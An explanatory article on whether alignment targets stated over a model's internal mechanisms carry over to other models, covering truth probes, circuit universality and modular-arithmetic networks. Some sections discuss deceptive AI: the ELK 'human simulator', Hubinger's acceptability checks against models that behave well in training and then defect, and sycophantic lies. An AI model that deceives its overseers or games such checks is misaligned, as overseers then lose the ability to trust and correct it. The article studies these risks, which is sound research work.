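# Universality of features and circuits, and whether alignment targets stated over a model's mechanisms carry over to other models

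## What a mechanism-based target is, and why it may fail in another model

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of its requirements are about behaviour, such as refusing certain requests or answering questions correctly. A *mechanism-based target* is a requirement on a system's internal representations or computations, and not only on its outputs. Such requirements became practical to discuss with mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs.

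One simple target of this kind is that a model's internal representation of what is true causes its answers. Suppose a user asks a language model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Answering "No" is correct but isn't enough to meet the target. The model must also represent the claim internally as false and answer "No" because of that representation, so that changing the representation would change the answer.

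Developers often retrain, fine-tune and replace their models, so a target that took months of work on one model is much more useful if it also applies to the next. A target is *portable* if people can apply and check it in a model other than the one they wrote it for. Portability isn't guaranteed, because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. It would be likely under *universality*, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

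### Reading and changing internal states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the list is 8,192 numbers long. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them, and the model turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model has computed about Sydney by the time it answers is somewhere in these numbers.

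Attention heads and neurons compute the updates. Attention heads carry information from one token's hidden state to another's, while neurons work on a single hidden state at a time. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) writes the activation of neuron $j$ as $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^j_{in}\mathbf{x} + b^j_{in})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}^j_{in}$ the neuron's input weights, $b^j_{in}$ a constant and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by this activation, to the hidden state.

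A *feature* is a property of the input or context that a model represents internally. Often a feature does not have a neuron to itself. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper therefore treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In the Sydney example, the feature is the truth of a statement. If this feature is a direction, the hidden states of true statements lie further along it than those of false ones.

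A *probe* tests for this. The researcher collects statements labelled true or false, records the model's hidden state for each at some layer, and fits a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts the label from the hidden state. The classifier's weights give a candidate truth direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with finding such directions in several model families and across several domains of fact, and notes that others found probes that failed to carry over between very different tasks.

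In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the simplest factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 on. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes in layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all the true ones as false and the false ones as true. The signal they used matched truth only in sentences without a "not". Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

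In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five types of truth ranging from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. They scored probes on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on any one type did well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own earlier answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data together worked on all five types and on the sycophantic lies. So when a probe fails on new material, the model may still have a general representation that the probe's training data was too narrow to pick out.

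A probe can show at most that information is present. The target also requires that the information *drive* the answer, and a researcher has to intervene to test that. A *steering direction* is a vector that the researcher adds to the hidden states to push the output toward a concept. If adding the supposed truth direction while the model processes the claim about Sydney moves its answer from "No" toward "Yes", the direction can affect the answer. This test doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

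*Ablation* tests this more directly. The researcher removes a component's output, or the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction, and checks what the model can no longer do. *Patching* replaces a component's output with one saved from another run. For example, the researcher runs the model on "Canberra is the capital of Australia", saves one attention head's output, and inserts it while the model processes the same sentence with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra". If the answer flips, that head carries information the answer depends on. Patching disturbs the computation less than deletion does, because the two prompts differ by only one word and the model itself produced the inserted values.

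A feature can be detectable in a model without influencing its output. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer and gave a false one. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Ablating the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of the 25 cases, whereas ablating a direction tied to the false answer token restored it in 11. This evidence comes from one model, a small set of prompts and a mediocre probe, but Ying and colleagues saw something similar at larger scale. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general truth direction slightly lowered performance. This is a problem for a target about truth, because the direction that tracks truth most widely may not be one that the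 model uses.

Probes and steering deal with one representation at a time. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Olah and colleagues traced one in InceptionV1 in which a car detector uses window detectors for the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors for the lower part. A circuit for the Sydney question might include heads that retrieve "Canberra", components that compare it with "Sydney", and others that produce "No" when the two differ. If someone could trace such a circuit, the target would become the fairly concrete requirement that the path to the answer include the comparison.

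### Why behaviour is not enough

Mechanism-based targets are used because a model can behave well for quite different internal reasons. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

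Two very different reporters would pass that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person watching would believe. In the training cases the person watching is right, so both reporters give identical answers and get the same score. If a plan then replaces the diamond with a fake but leaves the video looking normal, the direct translator reports the loss and the human simulator reports that all is well. Christiano and colleagues add that if the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a network of probabilities over named variables. No real model does this so neatly, but the worry does not depend on that assumption.

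The two reporters differ in which internal variables their answers depend on, and a mechanism-based target can specify those variables. Friedl et al. (2026) have since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, treating honesty as an agent's accurate report of its own beliefs. The Sydney case has the same structure. One model says "No" because it represents the claim as false, while another says "No" because it predicts that its graders will approve of that answer. The two models give the same outputs on questions the graders can grade.

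In about 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger designed a training scheme around a condition on a model's internals. He was concerned about deceptive models, which behave well during training so that they can behave otherwise later. He argued that an overseer should check throughout training for a condition that rules out deception in advance, rather than look for deception itself, which a capable deceiver would be working to hide. He called this condition an *acceptability predicate*. His standard example was myopia, which is roughly a model's indifference to anything beyond its immediate output.

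He stated the requirements over the whole space of possible models. Let $S(M)$ mean that model $M$ really is free of the catastrophic property, $A(M)$ that it meets the acceptability condition, and $O_A(M)$ that the overseer judges it to meet the condition. Acceptability has to imply safety, so for every model

$$A(M) \rightarrow S(M).$$

The overseer also has to be right about safe models, so for every model

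$$S(M) \wedge O_A(M) \rightarrow A(M).$$

Hubinger assumed nothing about models that are already deceptive, because they might fool an overseer. He therefore required that no single training step take a model straight from the acceptable region into the deceptive one. The two regions must be separated by a buffer of models that fail the check but are still harmless, and training must push any model in the buffer back toward the acceptable region.

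One objection is that training against such a check teaches a model to look acceptable without being so. Hubinger granted the risk but regarded it as ordinary overfitting, which he thought solvable as long as the model is not yet trying to deceive anyone. He left the agenda unfinished, and his views have since changed. Even within a single training run, his scheme requires $A$ to carry over from one set of weights to another, because the overseer has to evaluate it on a half-trained network and again after the next training step. Hubinger also wanted $A$ to be loose, because if it prescribed exactly how a model must work, developers could never train a model more competent than they knew how to specify.

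### Why "neuron 14" names nothing

The crudest way to state a mechanism-based target is by address, for example by requiring neuron 14 in layer 20 to be active when the statement is true. A network with two neurons and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, shows what goes wrong. One neuron computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is positive only when both inputs are on. The other computes $\max(0, a-b)$, which is positive only when $a$ is on and $b$ is off. The output is 3 times the first value minus 2 times the second. Suppose we swap the two neurons' positions, and each keeps its input weights, constant and output weight.

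| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | $\max(0, a+b-1)$, output weight 3 | $\max(0, a-b)$, output weight −2 |
| Neuron 2 | $\max(0, a-b)$, output weight −2 | $\max(0, a+b-1)$, output weight 3 |
| Activations for $a=1, b=1$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Output for $a=1, b=1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Activations for $a=1, b=0$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Output for $a=1, b=0$ | −2 | −2 |

The networks give the same output for every input. The requirement "neuron 1 is active when both inputs are on" holds in Network A and fails in Network B, although the networks differ only in how their neurons are numbered.

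*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the general rule and credits it to Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990). Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons of layer $\ell$. Replacing that layer's weights and constants with $PW_\ell$ and $Pb_\ell$, and the next layer's weights with $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$, leaves the network's function unchanged. This works because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before it gives the same result as reordering after it, and $P^\top$ then undoes $P$. For a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, the paper counts about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings, against roughly $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Which of these orderings a training run arrives at depends only on the random seed, which sets the run's starting point.

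Large language models have all this freedom and more. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists the changes that leave a transformer's function intact. They include reordering the attention heads in a layer and rotating the entire space of hidden states. The rotation leaves the function intact provided that every weight matrix that writes to the space applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the inverse, after the adjustable parts of the normalisation layers have been folded into their neighbours. A truth direction found by a probe in Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, and in a rotated copy of the model the same list points in an arbitrary direction unless it is rotated too.

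Network B still has the same mechanism as Network A. It contains the same two detectors, which anyone can find by comparing the weights. Some of the differences between separately trained networks seem to be harmless in the same way. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one image classifier to match another, then averaged the weights of the two. For ResNets trained on a small image dataset, every weighted average of the two networks performed about as well as the originals. Li and Shen came close to the same result for language models with 160 million parameters, but they tuned the alignment to make the averages perform well, so their result is weaker evidence. Good averages show that two networks are compatible once they are aligned, but not whether each network has a truth representation that drives its answers.

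### What a target may have to survive

The seriousness of the labelling problem depends on what happens to the model. When developers continue to train the same weights, as in fine-tuning and other post-training, addresses mostly still refer to the same components. Neuron 14 is still neuron 14, but its role may have changed. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training by training probes on the other kinds of truth and testing them on sycophantic lies. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.62. Post-training had moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from the others, so truth probes detected it less well than in the original model.

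When a model is retrained with a different seed, on the same data and with the same architecture, the old addresses no longer identify the same components. A researcher has to search for each component by what it does, and it may be missing. Gurnee and colleagues treat a change of seed as the smallest possible change, and study it to get a rough bound on how much similarity to expect under larger changes. This is reasonable for separate training runs, but a new seed is a harsher test than light fine-tuning, at least for targets that mention particular neurons or directions.

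Models of different sizes or families don't even share a format. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, fewer than in the 70-billion-parameter model, so a steering direction from the larger model has to be translated before it can be added to them. The number of layers and heads also differs, and models from different families differ in their training text and in how they split text into tokens. There may be no one-to-one correspondence between the parts of such models, so a target has to describe what is required without referring to the original model's parts.

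### The universality hypothesis

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same features before anyone proposed alignment targets that depend on the answer. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Because the same feature can appear in a different unit in each network, the researchers paired units across networks by how strongly their activity correlated over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, which shows that some features appeared reliably across networks while others appeared in only one.

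Part of the mismatch may arise because networks use different numbers of units to represent the same things. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart. Consistent with this, they found that groups of units in different networks spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces, although the individual units within those subspaces differed. A target stated over a subspace, unlike one stated over a single unit, would still apply despite that kind of variation.

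Five years later, Olah and colleagues made convergence a general claim and extended it from features to circuits: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They labelled the claim speculative. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They were also wary of correlations like those of 2015, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same images without being the same feature. They thought proper proof would require characterising a feature fully, finding the same feature in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each.

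They also said that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new model in it. If it is mostly false, they said, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Developers still change them, so in that case alignment targets would have to be worked out again for each release. John Wentworth's proposal to locate a model's internal search process and point it at a goal of our choosing depends on a related and bolder assumption, the natural abstraction hypothesis that a wide range of learners arrive at the same high-level concepts.

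*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of universality. *Strong universality* is the claim that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* is the claim that models draw on one family of solutions with common underlying principles, but which member of the family a given model learns is somewhat arbitrary. The paper's evidence, from small networks, supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. If strong universality held, a target could name one circuit for all similarly trained models, but under weak universality it would have to describe the family, and anyone checking a new model would first have to find out which member it had learned.

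Whether a target carries over also depends on how the two models are similar. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish functional universality (the same outputs for the same inputs), algorithmic universality (the same steps), representational universality (the same information in the hidden states) and implementation universality (individual components that do the same specialised job). Two models could both answer "No" about Sydney and both support an excellent truth probe, which would make them alike in function and representation. But if one uses that representation to answer and the other predicts what a grader wants to hear, they differ in algorithm, and the truth target holds only in the first.

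## Small arithmetic networks whose algorithms are fully known

Researchers can tell whether two models share an algorithm only if they know which algorithm each one runs. They know this best for small networks trained on arithmetic, because the task has a complete mathematical description that they can compare with the weights. The standard example is *modular addition*, in which the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. On a twelve-hour clock, $p$ is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

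Researchers train the network on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test it on the rest. It usually memorises the training pairs first and gets the test pairs right only much later, a delay called *grokking*. Since the network never trained on the test pairs, it must by then contain more than a memorised table.

### Adding with waves

Neel Nanda and others worked out in 2023 how a trained transformer does this. The network first turns each input into a point on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $(\cos(2\pi ka/p), \sin(2\pi ka/p))$. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, the number of times the point goes round the circle as $a$ runs through all its values. The network then combines the two points into the cosine and sine of $2\pi k(a+b)/p$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. Finally, its output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$. Networks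 use a few frequencies at once, and apart from scaling, the score for $c$ is

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For example, if $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, the sum is 8, so the right answer is $8 \bmod 7 = 1$.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
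| Score with $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both together | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone is enough to identify the right answer. With $k=1$, the wrong answer 2 comes close, scoring 0.62. With $k=2$, it scores −0.22, and the closest competitors are 4 and 5. Using both frequencies raises the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60.

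Now suppose two networks use the same algorithm, but one uses only $k=1$ and the other only $k=2$. A target that requires the wave of frequency 1 to determine the answer holds in the first network and fails in the second, although the second works just as well. If we multiply every number by 4 (modulo 7), all the sums stay correct and the wave of frequency 2 becomes a wave of frequency 1, so the two solutions differ only in how the numbers are labelled. A portable target would require the answer to depend on the cosine and sine of $2\pi k(a+b)/p$ for *some* $k$.

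### From addition to other groups

Modular addition belongs to a wider family of tasks, in which the goal is to combine two elements of a *group*. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, a neutral element, and an inverse for every element. The numbers 0 to $p-1$ form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called $S_5$, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

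Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses group *representations*, a mathematical term distinct from a model's internal representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. If $c$ is right, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so the wave algorithm is a special case. Each group has a finite list of basic representations, and a network can use any of them, much as it can use any frequency.

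The researchers trained transformers and networks with one hidden layer on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five objects ($S_5$) and of six, and the even permutations of five. In every case, the subspaces that the algorithm predicts accounted for over 93% of the variance in the embedding and output weights, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the predicted components. In the $S_5$ network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. They cite the consistent results across networks as evidence for weak universality.

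Their evidence against the strong form includes 50 runs on $S_5$ that differed only in seed. The networks most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which only distinguishes even rearrangements from odd ones, together with the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some learned a different four-dimensional representation or a five-dimensional one, and the number of representations learned also varied. Simplicity was a poor predictor of which representations a network learned. Some networks learned five-dimensional representations although four dimensions are enough, and networks learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one that performs better for the same total size of weights.

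The choice may be less arbitrary than this suggests. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, computed before training where the embeddings of an $S_5$ network should end up. They reasoned that the embeddings' subspace must respect the symmetries of the task, keep all 120 permutations distinct, and contain each representation it uses in full. Two subspaces tie as the smallest that meet these conditions, each with 16 of 120 dimensions, and the networks from all 20 seeds ended up in the same one. But a random starting point has about 13% of its embedding (by squared length) in each of the two, and when the researchers raised the other subspace's share to only 18%, all ten runs ended up there instead.

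Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams counted. Chughtai and colleagues counted a representation as learned if it had even a faint correlation with the output scores (above 0.005), whereas Jeong and colleagues asked which candidate dominated. Jeong and colleagues' networks also varied across seeds. The median network ended with about 90% of its embedding in the predicted subspace, but eight of the 20 had only 33% to 58% there and still generalised. A target that named the dominant subspace would have carried over to all 20 networks, but one that also forbade the use of anything else would have failed in several. The disagreement may also reflect a real difference between the tasks. When the modulus is prime, all frequencies are interchangeable, but the representations of $S_5$ differ in size and in what they can distinguish, which leaves fewer good options.

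A more basic dispute concerns what the $S_5$ networks compute. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They found neurons that test simple facts about the result, such as whether it moves the object in fifth place to first place. This happens if the first rearrangement moves the object from fifth place to some place $m$ and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to first. In their example, the first rearrangement contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on where it sends the object in fifth place. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it takes the object that it moves to first place. The two contributions add up to zero only when these places match. The rearrangements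 that share such a fact form a *coset*, and 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify any result.

Their most striking evidence comes from replacing the networks' ReLU neurons with absolute values. A ReLU outputs zero both for a match and for any negative sum, while an absolute value outputs zero only for a match. Across 128 networks, the replacement kept accuracy at 100% and cut the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Jeong and colleagues credit later work by Wu and others with reconciling the two descriptions. Still, two teams described the algorithm differently even though they had the same tiny networks and every possible input available. If Stander and colleagues are right, a target that required matrix multiplication would have failed even in the networks that inspired it.

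### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with $p=59$, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which only adds its inputs together. They concluded that the ordinary variant adds angles as described above, and called this solution the *clock*. The constant-attention variant has no easy way to multiply its inputs, and they found it using a different procedure, which they called the *pizza*.

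The pizza averages the two points on the circle. The line from the centre through their midpoint identifies the answer, and the network can read it off with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two points move toward opposite sides of the circle, and the signal weakens. For one frequency, the score for $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

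With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the right answer to $3+5$ now scores 0.62, compared with 1 under the clock. The sums $4+4$ and $2+6$ have the same answer, but it scores 1 for $4+4$ and 0.22 for $2+6$. Adding a second frequency makes up for the low score, since the right answer to $2+6$ scores 0.90 with $k=2$.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the variants apart. The first, *distance irrelevance*, is low when the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference $a-b$. It was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. The second measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. When the researchers kept only the three main circles in the embeddings, the clock network still got every sum right, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

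They then gradually increased attention from constant to ordinary, and the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. A modest change in architecture, with the same training data, seemed to change the algorithm, which looked like a counterexample to even weak universality. Networks can also learn algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for placing numbers on clean circles.

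### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, and it lets us work with each factor separately. For example, when we compute $8+11$ modulo 15, the sum leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. The sum also leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5, so the answer must be 4, 9 or 14. The answer is therefore 4, the only number on both lists.

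A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the paper uses a looser kind of list. A neuron with frequency $f$ that responds most strongly to one number also responds to numbers a few steps away. The step size $d$ is the number for which $fd$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. The paper calls the set of numbers the neuron responds to an *approximate coset*. In the table for $3+5$, the step for $k=1$ is 1, and the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2. For $k=2$ the step is 4, and the candidates are 4, 1 and 5. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets. Adding the waves finds the number the sets share, as the theorem does with its lists, except that membership in these sets is a matter of degree.

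The account assumes that neurons in the first layer are "simple". Before the ReLU, such a neuron computes

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n}\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are shifts specific to the neuron. Its output weights favour answers near $s_A+s_B$. The abstract algorithm consists of choosing some random frequencies and giving each one neurons with different shifts, so that they pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

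The paper also proves how many frequencies this takes. Suppose the network's score is a sum of $m$ waves with random frequencies. If

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. For $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only seven. This is in line with the three to eight frequencies that Nanda and others had found in trained transformers.

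McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under many training settings. In much of that range, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy, although later transformer layers also needed waves in $a+b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, every architecture tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This is the best evidence for the link to the Chinese remainder theorem, because there is no obvious reason why a network that merely added waves would tend to learn those frequencies.

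In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and pizza networks barely differ even in their circuits. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's activations form over all input pairs. The shape is a flat disc if each neuron has the same shift for both inputs, as in the pizza network, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the shifts are independent. The clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published formed a disc, like their pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance.

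The team then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. The distance between the distributions of neurons' preferred inputs was about 0.02 between clock and pizza networks, and roughly 0.1 between either of these and a plain network that adds the embeddings. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side learned the torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and suggest that universality may mean learning one shape or a projection of it. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally.

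The clock and the pizza are therefore a much weaker counterexample to universality than they first appeared, but the abstraction that unites them is loose. Its definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on how many neighbours to include, and according to the appendix, any wave-shaped neuron satisfies the central theorem. The abstraction is informative mostly because experiments found that the neurons are wave-shaped. This finding rules out a memorised table, but it leaves open which frequencies a network uses, how many neurons it devotes to each, and whether attention or ReLU neurons combine the inputs. The extension to all groups is a conjecture based on modular addition and on the coset circuits in $S_5$ and $S_6$.

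The abstract algorithm omits some details that matter in practice. On the disc, pairs of inputs from opposite sides of the circle all land near the centre, where the signal is weak, while the torus has no such weak spot. Someone who knew only that a network runs the abstract algorithm could not predict which sums it would get wrong first if damaged. The abstraction is therefore detailed enough for a target that requires a network to compute sums rather than look them up, but not for one that requires equal reliability on every pair.

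### How training selects the circuit

Even when the data, architecture and algorithm stay the same, the circuit can change with the *learning rule*, the method that computes a learning signal for each neuron and converts it into weight changes. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They estimated how many first-layer neurons a network really uses from the lengths $a_j$ of the neurons' outgoing weight vectors. Their effective count is

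$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

which is 256 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight.

With the widely used optimiser Adam, the effective count was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the learning signals to the same size for every neuron, the count rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. They attribute the concentrated circuits to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and outweighs the learning signal in neurons where that signal is weak. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron produced the same spread, which supports this explanation. The count varied little between seeds, so the training method mattered much more than chance here.

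The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is fairly good. Waves in $a+b-c$, fitted only on the training pairs, gave the right answer for every held-out pair. However, they explained only 57% of the variance in the concentrated networks' scores and 42% in the distributed networks' scores, so the networks share a way of getting the right answer, but much of their output comes from something else. Sager and colleagues also ruled out the pizza algorithm, because distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network. This fits the torus result, since these networks also receive their inputs side by side.

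The difference between the circuits appeared when the researchers trained the networks on a new operation and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until test accuracy reached 90%.

| Starting point | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |
| Training from scratch | 1,410 | 1,200 |

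Subtraction uses the same waves as addition but combines them differently, and only the concentrated circuit helped the network learn it faster. Much of that advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which were available for learning something new. After the researchers removed them, the network took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 652 in the matching runs that kept them. Multiplication does not share addition's waves, and neither circuit helped the network learn it. The distributed circuit was more robust to random deletion of neurons. A target stated only over the algorithm would not distinguish the two networks, although one of them learns a related task more than twice as fast.

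Circuit size is an even less portable target. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the researchers removed first-layer neurons one at a time while accuracy stayed at 95%. This left 33 to 98 neurons in the concentrated networks and 138 to 229 in the distributed ones. A small circuit found this way may reflect the optimiser as much as the task.

### What carries over to language models

Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small network, and a mathematical basis in which to write any function it could compute. Researchers who study language models have none of these. They also have no theory of the task comparable to group theory, so they can't write down in advance how a network might represent the truth of a statement. Jeong and colleagues' method depends on such a theory. Their predicted subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure, and it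 works no better than a random subspace of the same size when the group elements reach the network through an ordinary encoder.

Some of the findings about training may carry over more easily. Sager and colleagues found that 24% of neurons were nearly unused in a 30-million-parameter language model trained using Adam with the older form of weight decay. Balancing the decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3%. But under AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the share was only 0.9% before any balancing, so the effect may be small in models trained that way. They did not test whether these language models shared an algorithm.

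The arithmetic networks refute the idea that training on the same data always produces the same circuit, but they are a poor guide to how often language models converge. Language models might converge more, because prime moduli make many frequencies exactly equivalent and ordinary text probably contains no such exact equivalences. They might also converge less, because a language model learns many tasks at once with shared components, which gives it far more ways to reach the same answers than a network that only adds.

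## Whether different models contain the same features

For modular addition, researchers can work out mathematically which features to look for. They can't do this for language models, so to compare two of them, they must first choose a unit of comparison. The simplest unit is a single neuron. The main alternative is a feature found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary.

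### Neurons in models with different seeds

Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons in one GPT-2 model have a counterpart in models that differ only in their random seed. They ran five versions each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first version of each model, they found the neuron in each of the other four versions whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

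A search through tens of thousands of candidates will turn up some high correlations by luck. To allow for this, the researchers replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them and searched again. Their measure for neuron $i$, the *excess correlation*, is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right),$$

where $M$ is the set of other versions, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of version $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they knew of no principled place to draw the line.

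In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified as universal, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size. If an alignment target referred to a typical neuron, the chance that a model trained from a different seed had a close counterpart would be between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 25.

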